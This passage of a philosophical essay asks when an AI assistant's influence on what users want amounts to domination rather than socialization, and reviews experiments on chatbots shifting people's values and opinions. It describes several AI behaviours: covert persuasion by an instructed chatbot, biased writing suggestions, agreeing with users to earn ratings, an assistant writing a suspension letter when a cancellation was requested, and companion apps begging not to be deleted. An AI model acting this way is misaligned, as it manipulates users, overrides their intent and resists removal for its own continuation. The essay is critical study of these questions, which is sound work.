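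The friend and the assistant differ in ways that a transcript would not show. The user knows that the friend has moved twice for work, and takes that into account. The friend has met the partner, can see the user hesitate, and will hear about it for years if the move goes badly. The user also has another friend, who never left home and would have brought up the partner first. Few users know which choice an assistant tends to favor on such a question, and many may not suspect that it favors one.

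The friend's words can also stay the same while the circumstances change. Suppose the friend works for the company making the offer, will get a bonus if the user accepts, and doesn't mention the job or the bonus. Most people would call the same advice manipulative. Or suppose the friend has nothing to gain but has become the only person the user consults about anything important. Then the friend has considerable power over the user, even if the friend always uses it kindly.

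Finally, suppose that everyone in town with a job offer elsewhere asks this same friend for advice and hears the same considerations in the same order. The friend may influence each of them only slightly, and each may be content with the advice. But over the years the town could lose many people who would otherwise have stayed, and none of them would think of the friend as the reason they left. The maker of an AI assistant already advises far more people than this friend does.

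## Tests for telling power from socialization

Most people think differently of the friend's advice once they learn of the secret bonus, even though the words are the same. Philosophers and social theorists have proposed several such facts as the one that separates power from socialization, and their proposals are easiest to compare on a single set of cases.

Suppose five people each have an offer of a better-paid job in another city and a partner who would rather stay. Each comes to want the job more, but for a different reason. One grew up in a faith that teaches people to use their talents. The parents sincerely believed it, and their child, now an adult, could leave the faith, though this would hurt the family. Another has spent thirty years reading a newspaper that openly praises people who move for work. The paper makes its money from subscriptions and gains nothing when a reader moves.

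The other three each ask an assistant and get the same reply, which is entirely true and puts career first. The paid assistant puts career first because the employer secretly pays the assistant's maker for each user who accepts the job. The skewed assistant does it because of its training text and its raters' preference for specifics, and nobody at the maker chose this order or profits from it. The checked assistant has the same skew, but its user asks for the case against moving, looks up rents in the new city, talks to the partner, and keeps only the reasons that hold up.

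Most people would object to the paid assistant but not to the newspaper or to advice that the user has checked. Few consider an ordinary religious upbringing domination. A test that gives a different result on these four cases needs a good argument to support it. Intuitions are weakest about the skewed assistant, so a test would help most there.

### A stake in the answer

Lukes's 1974 condition, a conflict of interests, often requires an observer to know people's real interests. A "conflict of interest" in the ordinary sense is easier to establish. An adviser has one if the adviser gains from a particular answer, whether or not that answer is right. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has one even when the patient needs surgery. This weaker condition is the one worth testing, because an investigator can check it from contracts and accounts without deciding what is best for the patient.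 It also explains why the friend's bonus matters.

The main difficulty with looking for a stake is that people with nothing to gain can shape others just as thoroughly. A teacher who drills pupils in a doctrine out of conviction has no stake in the ordinary sense. Stakes are also very common. Parents hope for grandchildren nearby, and chemistry teachers like it when pupils choose chemistry. A stake is a reason to look more closely at the advice, but it doesn't show that the adviser's gain influenced it.

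### Acceptance that power itself produced

The British philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) states in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that same power produced their acceptance. He called this the critical theory principle, after the tradition of social thought it comes from. He wanted criticism that did more than set the critic's values against other people's.

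Bernard Williams had worked out the test more fully in *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of his book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). It applies when one group has more power than another and at least professes a story about why this is right, which the weaker group generally accepts. If the stronger group's power is the basic cause of that acceptance, the acceptance does not make the arrangement legitimate, and the arrangement is to that extent unjust.

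Williams accepted the obvious reply that the origin of a belief has no bearing on its truth. Children learn that Paris is the capital of France because the law makes them go to school, but the belief is still true. He also thought that persuasion is a kind of power, and called much successful education "a benign form of seduction". The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had proposed comparing people's beliefs with those they would reach in a discussion free of improper power. Williams objected that nobody can say in general, before the discussion starts, which power is improper. He asked instead whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it.

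Williams then described how people at the bottom of a hierarchy might reason their way out of believing that it is just. They notice that they believe this only because members of the higher rank taught them to. They see that the teachers' authority comes from the hierarchy, so the teachers are in a good position to call it just only if it is just. They also see that the teachers' position would probably lead them to believe in their own authority whether or not they had any, so nothing is left to support the belief that the hierarchy is just.

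Pupils who reason in the same way about geography reach a different conclusion. Teachers have no obvious motive to lie about capital cities, and pupils also learn from the lessons other ways to check, such as looking at a map.

This test is attractive because a critic can use it without a theory of justice and without knowing what anybody really wants. The critic only has to show that a particular source lacks the authority it claims. Nobody has to be lying, since both ranks may sincerely believe the story.

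But Williams admitted that it is hard to decide what power has "produced". Critics often notice that an arrangement suits the people at the top and conclude that this is why everyone accepts it, but he thought that conclusion needed further argument. The meaning of "properly understood" is also unclear. Almost any belief will survive if people judge it by everything else they currently believe, but if they judge it by an outsider's standards, the result depends entirely on those standards.

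Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle identifies circular reasoning, which is not always a sign of domination. Citizens may accept their government because they identify with it, perhaps because of how it treats other people. For example, a majority might feel close to its rulers because the rulers keep a minority down. State power has produced the majority's acceptance, so the case fails Williams's test. But the state is not coercing the majority, and Aytac would say these citizens are biased, not dominated.

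The principle applies only loosely to the job offer, because wanting a job does not justify anybody's power. Most users have probably never considered whether the maker's influence over them is legitimate. The closest they come to accepting a justification for it is believing that the assistant gives balanced advice. If they believe this because the assistant always covers both sides and describes itself as neutral, they are relying on the source whose reliability is in doubt.

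Williams thought his reasoning extended to other moral beliefs. In its general form, if people learn that they hold a moral belief only because of somebody's power, and that whoever has that power benefits from the belief, they have no reason to keep it. Applied to wants, the test is whether the user would drop the new enthusiasm on understanding why the career came first.

### Resisting a want on learning its history

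The American philosopher John Christman developed a similar idea for desires. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he starts by accepting the sceptic's point about socialization, that no person is self-made.

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. The person paid attention to how the desire developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. The lack of resistance must not be due to something that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

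Here the person who has the want decides whether it is acceptable. They judge their actual history, so no one has to imagine how they would have turned out with different parents. The approach also accommodates tradition. According to a review of Christman's later book, *The Politics of Persons*, a person can be autonomous on his account while living by deep commitments they have never questioned.

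In his 2009 book, Christman asks whether people would feel alienated from a value after reflecting on its history. According to Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012), the conditions concern a person's basic values and commitments. The person reflects at length, and in a variety of circumstances, on how a value arose. They are autonomous if they would not then feel and judge that the value has no place in an acceptable story of their life.

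Quante objects that alienation comes in degrees. If mild unease counts as alienation, hardly anyone is autonomous about anything. If only deep alienation counts, the condition is too weak, because only people who cannot present even a "minimally settled sense" of who they are fail it. The later version is also a poor fit for assistants. A user who learns that the reply put the salary first for no good reason might be annoyed, but is unlikely to feel that their life story no longer makes sense. The 1991 resistance condition is more useful here.

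Both versions have trouble with people whose upbringing has taught them to approve of it. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses an example that the philosopher Marilyn Friedman used against a related theory. A woman raised to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. Friedman thought the woman might be more autonomous if she trusted her dislike of the dishes and questioned her wish to be obedient. Yet if someone explained to her how she came to value obedience, she would probably say that her parents had brought her up well.

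Christman can reply that this upbringing inhibited her self-reflection. He is probably right, but then an observer must decide which upbringings do that, and the test was meant to avoid relying on an observer. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman also concedes that requiring self-reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

### Influence that people cannot see

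In their 2019 work on online manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum focus on how an influence works. They define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. An influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become so. On this view, a manipulator gets around the person's judgement instead of giving reasons and leaving the decision to them, as an adviser can.

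The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar disagree that manipulation has to be hidden. A price of £9.99 seems lower than £10 even to shoppers who know the trick. They count influence as manipulative if it undermines someone's ability to choose among their options in a way that advances their own goals. But they also object to concealing a fact that would have made the persuasion less effective, such as a seller's conflicting advertisement of the same product to somebody else. The employer's payment is a fact of this kind.

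An advantage of this approach is that an investigator can often prove concealment. It also suggests a remedy, since a maker can disclose what it has hidden.

However, much of any upbringing is hidden from the child. Children pick up accents, tastes and ideas about what makes a good job long before they can think critically about them. Colburn suggests limiting the complaint to covert influence, where a person is necessarily, and not just accidentally, unaware of what explains the preference. Most preferences, including the wish to eat or sleep, form unconsciously without harming anyone's autonomy. A rough check is whether the influence would survive discovery. Someone who learns that they like rice because their parents served it every day will usually go on liking it, but someone who learns about the employer's payment will usually reconsider the advice.

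Some harms also do not show up when one looks at a single person's deliberation. Benn and Lazar think that online advertising has only a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour, and that this makes the wrong to each person less serious. They object more to the power that these effects, added together, give a few people over the group.

### Power that nobody can check

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom directly addresses complaints about who holds power. Lukes summarizes it in the preface published by Circus Bazaar: people are free if they do not depend on the arbitrary or uncontrolled will of others. Under this definition, a person with a kind master is still not free. Lukes writes, "Doors are open and the doorkeepers are restrained." One sign of this freedom is that people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

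The exact condition is that one party could interfere in another's choices without the other having any control over it. Aytac points out that, for Pettit, nobody has to use this power. A critic therefore needs to show only that the maker could change the framing at will and that users could neither detect nor contest the change. The critic does not need to know what users would otherwise have wanted, or even whether their wants have changed.

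The same feature makes the condition very broad. Parents have more uncontrolled power over a toddler than any company has over an adult. Theorists also disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Pettit's sign of freedom is unreliable for third-dimensional power, because people whose wants have changed to suit the powerful may feel no fear. A user chatting happily with an assistant would easily pass Pettit's test. Lukes similarly notes in the preface that people may not resent domination if they see it as legitimate.

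### Relations that people can reverse or leave

Foucault's late idea of a state of domination suggests testing whether a person can answer back, reverse the power relation, or leave. This test explains why people worry more about prisons and some marriages than about newspapers.

A swindler at a railway station is a hard case for a test based on whether people can leave. The traveller who hands over money could have walked away at any moment, but stayed because of what the swindler said. Being able to leave protects people only if they can see a reason to go. Where they can go also matters, since another assistant may have the same skew.

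### The six tests applied to the five people

In the table, a case fails a test if, by that test, the influence is more than ordinary socialization.

| Test | Parents' faith | Newspaper | Paid assistant | Skewed assistant | Checked assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in the answer | Disputed | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Williams: belief would not survive understanding its source | Disputed | Passes | Fails | Disputed | Passes |
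| Christman: person would resist on learning the history | Passes | Passes | Fails | Disputed | Passes |
| Hidden influence | Disputed | Passes | Fails | Disputed | Passes |
| Pettit: uncontrolled power | Disputed | Passes | Fails | Fails | Disputed |
| Foucault: no reversal or exit | Disputed | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The newspaper passes every test because it is open about its leanings and has competitors. A paper would do worse if it were the only one in a remote town, or if its owner secretly profited when readers' views changed.

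Five of the six tests give disputed results for parents who pass on their faith to their child. Whether the parents have a stake in the child's belief depends on what counts as a stake. They make no money from it, but they would be sad to lose a shared religious life. That sadness seems too much like ordinary love to call a conflict of interest, though a critic who thinks religion is harmful may disagree.

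Williams's test raises a problem of circularity. If the faith teaches that children should trust their parents in religious matters, the parents' authority and the truth of the faith support each other, as in the hierarchy he described. A believer will answer that experience, argument or scripture provides independent support. An unbeliever will deny this, and the test cannot settle their disagreement.

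The other three disputes about the parents depend on the child's age. A six-year-old cannot recognize the influence, has little control over it and cannot leave. At thirty, the same person knows where the faith came from, can argue with the parents about it and can stop going to services. The power relation may even reverse as the parents age and come to rely on their child. An ordinary upbringing therefore passes these tests largely because the parents' power declines and the child becomes able to question what they taught. Christman's test avoids the problem because it depends on the adult's view, and the adult in this example knows the history and does not mind.

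The skewed assistant is a disputed case under three tests. Nobody gains from the skew, so it does not meet the benefit condition in Williams's general version. But there is no reason to think raters' liking for specific answers is a good guide to how much a career should matter. A user who understood this might keep the reasons and ignore their order. Christman's test gives different results for different users, because some would not mind the skew and others would ask for the whole answer again with the partner first. This variation is reasonable when judging one person's want, but it makes the test awkward for judging a default that affects everybody.

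The assistant's skew is a hidden influence, since it shows only across many conversations and users could not easily discover it. But Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require manipulation to be intentional, and nobody intended the skew, so by their account it is not manipulation. The assistant fails Pettit's test whatever the skew's origin, because its maker could strengthen or reverse the skew at any time without telling anyone.

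The case of the checked assistant is disputed only under Pettit's test. The user was free in this decision because they looked for the other side and so kept control over it. But the maker can still set the default, and the user is unlikely to check every reply so carefully. The user therefore still faces a power that neither they nor anyone else controls.

### The fox and the grapes

Sometimes a person's wants shrink to fit their options without anyone else shaping those wants. Jon Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, and his example is the fox that decided the grapes it could not reach were sour.

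Elster approves of a similar process he calls character planning, in which someone who knows that an option is closed deliberately learns to enjoy what is available. The person who has to turn down the job might take up something they could only do in their present city. According to Elster, character planning tends to make the available options look better, while sour grapes make the unavailable ones look worse, often more than necessary.

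Adaptation is hard to distinguish from character planning. Colburn finds three distinctions in Elster and rejects them all as they stand. Elster says that adaptation is "purely causal", but character planning has causes too. He says that adaptation happens behind the person's back, but so does getting hungry. He also says that adaptation comes from drives, whereas character planning comes from preferences about one's preferences. Friedman's obedient wife is a counterexample, because her wish to be obedient may suppress her dislike of doing the dishes without her noticing.

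Colburn's own test is whether the influence is covert. The fox can keep its new opinion only if it doesn't know where that opinion came from, while a person who plans their character knows why they are doing it.

Suppose a user decides, after years of failed job applications, that ambitious people are shallow. Nobody wanted the user to think this, and no assistant said it. No shaper could have a stake in the change, Williams's test has no power to identify as its cause, and there is no relationship to examine on Pettit's or Foucault's account. But the change is covert in Colburn's sense, and the user might well resist it on learning how it came about. The two tests that concern the person's mind are therefore met, even though nobody's power produced the change in what the user wants.

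Elster doubted that rulers could produce such resignation because he thought it was a by-product, which nobody can bring about by aiming at it, just as people cannot fall asleep by trying hard. Lukes finds this far from obvious, and adds that there may be feedback, in which the subjects' resignation benefits the rulers and the arrangement encourages more resignation. Lukes is right that this can happen. If employers in the user's town had agreed not to hire people from the user's neighbourhood, they would be partly responsible for the user's resignation. But someone would have to show that the employers had restricted the options, because the user's sour grapes would look the same if they had not.

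An assistant could contribute to either character planning or sour grapes. If a user asks for help making peace with staying and the assistant suggests things to enjoy about the city, it is helping with character planning. If it agrees that the lost job was probably awful because it has learned that users rate it more highly when it agrees, it is encouraging sour grapes.

### Combining the tests

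Some of these tests do little to separate the cases. Foucault's test gives the same result for the newspaper and all three assistants. Lukes's original condition about real interests mostly restates a judgement the critic has already made. Someone who thinks the user ought to stay will conclude that the reply worked against the user's interests, and someone who favours the move will not. Pettit's test does distinguish the newspaper from the paid and skewed assistants, but it would give the same result if neither assistant's reply had changed what anyone wanted, so it is a poor test of the shaping of wants, though a good one of a company's position.

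The tests about stakes, hidden influence and resistance do better, and they are worth combining because they fail in different cases. Suppose that shaping someone's wants is domination only if the shaper gains from the new want, the person cannot easily discover this, and the person would resist the want on discovering it. The case of the paid assistant meets all three conditions. The cases of the newspaper and the checked assistant do not, and neither does that of the fox, since no one else shaped its wants. The parents' case does not meet them either, even if their hopes count as a stake, because their child knows where the faith came from and does not mind.

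This criterion largely answers the sceptic's objection, because it distinguishes between influences without assuming that anyone has wants free of influence. It applies to parents and friends as well as companies. By this criterion, a parent who secretly took money to recruit a child into a sect would be acting wrongly.

But the obedient wife is a serious problem for the combined test. Her husband gains from her obedience, but she would not resist, so the test doesn't count her upbringing as power, precisely because that upbringing succeeded. Pettit and Foucault help explain why her approval is weak evidence that nothing is wrong if she has no income of her own and no way to leave or to restrain her husband. The test therefore needs a further condition, that a person's acceptance counts only if the consequences of refusing would have been bearable. An upbringing that leaves the adult free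 to go then still counts as socialization, but the one John Stuart Mill described for Victorian wives does not.

No formula settles every case, so somebody still has to judge how bad the consequences of leaving can be before a person is no longer free to leave. A believer whose family would be hurt can leave, but it is less clear whether one whose family would never speak to them again can. This is still easier to judge than what a person really wants, and people who disagree about religion can often agree about it.

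The skewed assistant does not dominate its user by this standard, since nobody gains from the skew. Pettit's complaint about uncontrolled power still gives a reason to want outside checks on the maker, even if every user is content. But if the maker found that the skew brought users back more often and kept quiet about it, the maker would have a hidden stake and be in much the same position as the one that took the employer's money, at least towards users who would object if they knew.

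## What experiments show about assistants changing what people value

The skewed assistant matters only if its replies change what people want, which an experiment can test. Researchers randomly assign people to talk to an assistant or do something else. The two groups start out alike on average, so if they differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the conversation caused the difference. The second group shows what people would have wanted without the conversation. This is the relevant counterfactual, which Lukes had to infer from East Chicago. But random assignment does not show whose interests a change serves. If people who talked to the assistant want the job more than the others do, someone still has to argue that this is bad for them.

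An experiment may find any of four kinds of change that are easy to confuse. The user with the job offer might come to overestimate how far the salary will go in the new city. They might reach a new judgment about a particular case, for instance that the partner is being unfair. Their value priorities might shift while they are deciding, so that advancement counts for more and loyalty for less. Or they might acquire a lasting want, one they still have weeks later. A lasting want comes closest to what Lukes described, since the contented residents of a steel town accept the smoke over the long term. A brief change can still matter a great deal if the user signs the contract while it lasts.

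### A shift that faded by the next task

Rahman and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the job offer case. Their 200 American participants each completed three rounds in about half an hour. In each round, they read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote that person advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was the job offer. In another, an 18-year-old wants to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law. In the third, a young man is about to leave a household that relies on him to care for a sibling with a learning disability.

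Only the second round differed between groups. Before writing their advice, 150 participants talked for up to ten minutes to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, with 50 participants per model. The researchers told the assistants to act as a thinking partner and never recommend anything, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers had compiled from the same three models' outputs.

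The questionnaire describes various people and asks participants how similar they are to each one, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers used the answers to calculate how much more weight a person gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, than to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Every group began slightly on the social side. After the conversations, all three assistant groups had moved to the personal side, shifting 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did. Dividing these differences by the spread of people's scores gives *d*, a common measure of effect size, which was between 0.37 and 0.51 here. A *d* of 0.5 would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 69% of it.

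Nearly all of this movement came from higher ratings for achievement and power. Participants' ratings of concern for others hardly fell. In the job offer example, the user would care about the partner about as much as before but care more about getting ahead.

The third round used a new dilemma and no AI, and the assistant groups no longer differed detectably from the readers. With 50 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a small remaining effect. More importantly, participants never went back to the dilemma they had discussed. Someone who had talked about the job offer might still have thought the person should take it, even after the participant's general priorities had returned to normal. The researchers also did not score which way the advice leaned, so nobody knows whether the shift affected what participants recommended.

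The cause is uncertain too. Rahman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a bias in the models themselves, since earlier audits found that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, educated and rich populations. All three assistants moved people in almost the same direction, which fits this explanation. But the conversation groups also spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second round, compared with nine for the readers, and the extra thinking could itself have moved them. No group talked to an assistant that put relationships first either. If such a group had also moved towards personal values, the cause would be talking a dilemma through rather than the assistant's framing.

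### Moral judgments two weeks later

Those assistants had no instructions to change anybody's mind, but Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot such instructions in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Their 53 participants from the University of Hong Kong, mostly in their early twenties, rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One act was a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler because the pupil fell asleep in class.

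After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and, as instructed, tried to shift the rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated it a third time about two weeks later.

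The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for severity if it was below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for severity, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later, though only 26 people provided usable data. Average ratings barely changed after the unrelated chats.

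This design is vulnerable to a statistical error called regression to the mean. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one next time, even if nothing happens in between, because extreme answers are partly due to chance, such as a bad mood or a hasty reading. Here, regression to the mean would lower high ratings and raise low ones, which is also what the chatbot was instructed to do. The average for the unrelated chats could hide this effect, because decreases in high ratings and increases in low ones would offset each other.

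Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the comparison ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings the chatbot targeted did. Regression to the mean therefore does not explain the immediate effect.

The evidence at two weeks is weaker. By then, the comparison ratings that had started high had also fallen (p = 0.005), although nobody had argued for leniency. Among ratings that had started low, the persuaded and comparison sets did not differ significantly in how they changed after the conversation (p = 0.120). Settling the matter would require comparing the total change from first rating to last in persuaded and unpersuaded ratings with similar starting points, but Teng and colleagues do not report those totals.

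Their summary measure of persuasion has a related fault. A fall from 8 to 7 counts as +0.125 if the chatbot argued for leniency, but as −0.125 if it talked about pets. Ratings that merely drifted towards the middle of the scale would therefore look like successful persuasion in the first condition and the opposite in the second.

Five minutes of directed conversation can change a moral judgment, and some of the change probably lasts for two weeks. The second and third ratings did not differ significantly, so the abstract's claim that the effect grew stronger over that time is not well supported. "Moral values" in the title is also too strong, because participants changed their verdicts on particular acts, and their views on how severely to punish the people involved did not reliably change with them.

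Participants rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants did not notice the persuasion. The evidence is indirect, since people can like a chatbot and still notice that it is steering them.

### Assistants that finish people's sentences

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these writers were twice as likely as people without AI help to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. In a survey afterwards, their own opinions leaned the same way.

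In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people to test two fairly innocent explanations of why writers' attitudes shifted. One was that the suggestions contained good arguments, which would have persuaded anyone who read them. The other was that the writers didn't realize the assistant was biased, and would have discounted its suggestions if they had.

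The first experiment, described by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, was about standardized testing in schools. As one group typed, the assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing without help. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who saw neither the suggestions nor the list. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

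The arguments alone therefore do not explain the whole shift, but it is unclear what the writing adds. People may infer their opinion from what they have just written, adjust it to match, or have one side's points fresher in their minds. About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. This favours the last explanation, although people who reject every suggestion may differ from the others in other ways.

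In the second experiment, the researchers asked participants weeks in advance for their opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. They warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in participants' opinions, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

These results are a problem for the idea that an influence is acceptable if people keep their new opinions after finding out about it. Participants who were told about the bias afterwards did keep their new opinions, so the influence passes that test. But most people in these experiments denied that the assistant had affected their thinking. They had learned that the suggestions were biased, but not that their own opinions had shifted, and people have no reason to resist a change they don't think has happened.

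Warnings do work in some settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified tissue samples with the help of an AI that made systematic errors, then classified more samples alone. Those who had read a warning about the AI's errors carried less of its bias into the second task. The right answer depended on whether a sample had more dark or light cells, so warned participants could look again and count. A warning may help less when someone weighs a salary against a relationship, because they have nothing similar to count.

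*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) suggests why people don't notice the influence of AI writing suggestions. Bhat interviewed 19 people and traced ideas through 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them had become a central part of writing, at the expense of working out what to say. The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. This is close to what Foucault meant by governing people through their own choices.

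### What people ask Claude to decide

In these experiments, researchers chose the topics participants wrote about and biased the assistant they wrote with. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead studied ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during a week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain did this work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they had data that outside researchers cannot get. Claude models read and rated the conversations to protect users' privacy.

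The study's central idea is "situational disempowerment", the extent to which people's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. The study's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead them to believe the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs before nature. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they then send.

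Transcripts rarely reveal what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly counted conversations in which a distortion could occur. They recorded a potential distortion of value judgments when a user let Claude answer moral questions for them, for instance by asking whether a partner was manipulative and accepting the answer. They recorded a potential distortion of actions when a user delegated decisions or messages that depend on values. Some users kept returning for the exact wording of every text to a romantic interest.

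Severe potential of either kind appeared in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. At least moderate potential for some distortion, including of beliefs, was much more common in personal conversations. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1% of those about software development. These figures are approximate. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

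Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, including cases where people sent a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. They found no distorted value judgments in this sample.

They rightly warn that this is not reassuring. The method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, but someone whose values had changed to suit another party would have no regret to express. Bachrach and Baratz's rule about grievances would miss the same people.

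Users seem to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave above-average approval to those with moderate or severe potential. Approval was well below average when users showed regret over an action or a value judgment, but above average when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

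Training assistants on such ratings might reinforce the pattern, so Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind used to score replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that the model scored highest. Selecting replies this way made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common, so the scoring neither reproduced users' apparent preference for them nor counteracted it.

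This whole framework depends on the idea of "authentic" values. Sharma and colleagues describe values as deep guiding principles that each person must discover for themselves, citing the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. This assumes that people already have such values to discover. Foucault doubted that, and a sceptic would object that parents and schools instilled whatever values a person finds.

Regret is also an unreliable sign of a person's true values. Someone who sends a former partner a message drafted by an assistant and gets blocked may regret it only because it failed. The data support a more modest claim, that some people later reject what they did on an assistant's advice. This is worrying whether or not people have a true self.

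### Changing what people do without changing what they want

An assistant can change what users do without changing what they want, as with a regretted message. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, produced a clearer case in an experiment with 360 participants. In one condition, the assistant was asked to write a cancellation letter but relied on earlier exchanges with the user and wrote a suspension letter instead. Three quarters of the participants in that condition sent it, and eleven of those who did still said at the end that they wanted to cancel.

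The assistant changed the outcome for those eleven without changing what they wanted. This is a serious fault but not third-dimensional power, because they would have had a complaint as soon as they read the letter properly.

Companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, present a similar problem when users say goodbye. Yang cites research showing that emotional appeals at that moment can prolong conversations. Yang also collected 118 public accounts of AI systems and their users, some of which describe companions that begged not to be deleted or brought up shared experiences. The companies behind these apps generally gain when people stay.

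However, a longer conversation shows only that the user stayed, perhaps out of guilt or politeness while wanting to leave. To show that the companion changed what users want, a study would have to ask them a week later whether they hoped to spend more time with it, and compare their answers with those of users whose companion had said goodbye.

### Compared with a person or a page of text

Experiments have shown most clearly that assistants can change beliefs and opinions. The writing studies are one source of evidence, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. There is also good evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgments in the short term. Only one experiment shifted participants' value priorities, and they shifted back within the session. None of these studies showed that an assistant had permanently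 changed something participants wanted for their own lives.

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still call this ordinary socialization. To count against that view, a study would have to compare the assistant with something ordinary, such as a human adviser or the same content on a page. Teng and colleagues compared moral argument with small talk, which shows only that argument works, and that was already known. A friend who argued for leniency for five minutes might have done just as well. People have always asked their friends whether they were in the wrong, and Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group to show whether asking an assistant has a different effect.

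Teng and colleagues suggest that an assistant's influence may last longer than a person's, citing a 2014 study by Huang, Kendrick and Yu in which conformity to other people's opinions wore off within about three days. But the two experiments tested different kinds of influence. Learning what other people think is a much weaker influence than five minutes of argument that responds to one's own reasons, so the longer effect may come from the argument, whether a person or a chatbot makes it.

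Two studies directly compared the influence of AI with that of people. Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political issues when it had personal information about its opponent. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their own answer about a third of the time. Working with a biased AI increased the bias in people's own judgments more than working with other people did.

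Both results suggest that an assistant can have more influence than a person in the same position. But they come from studies of political debate and reading faces, which are very different from deciding where to live.

The biased suggestions also moved opinions more than the same arguments in a list did, and conversation moved value priorities more than a fixed text did. The second comparison is less exact, because the fixed text only restated what was already in the dilemma, while a live assistant could raise new considerations.

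Some evidence also supports the sceptic. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers deliberately changed people's value priorities, usually by small to medium amounts. The assistants' effect was about the same size. After one 30-minute exercise in which people convinced themselves to care more about others, the change was still detectable four weeks later. The assistants' influence on values therefore looks unexceptional in size and duration. It is unusual mainly because nobody was trying to change anyone's values.

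### A decisive experiment

In a better experiment, researchers would recruit people who really face the job offer dilemma, ask how much each of them wants the job, and then randomly assign each person to one of five groups.

- One group talks to an assistant that puts the career first.
- Another talks to the same assistant, now set to put the partner first.
- A third reads, as plain text, conversations that people in the career-first group had.
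- A fourth spends the same amount of time with a human adviser, who raises the same considerations in the same career-first order.
- The last group gets nothing from the researchers and does whatever it would have done anyway, such as searching online or ringing a friend.

If the career-first and partner-first groups came to want different things, the framing would be the cause. If both groups wanted the job more than the group left alone did, the cause would be something about talking to an assistant, whichever consideration came first. Comparing them with the readers would show how much the exchange adds to the words. The group with a human adviser would provide the comparison that the socialization objection calls for, since the words and their order would be nearly the same and the main difference would be who delivered them.

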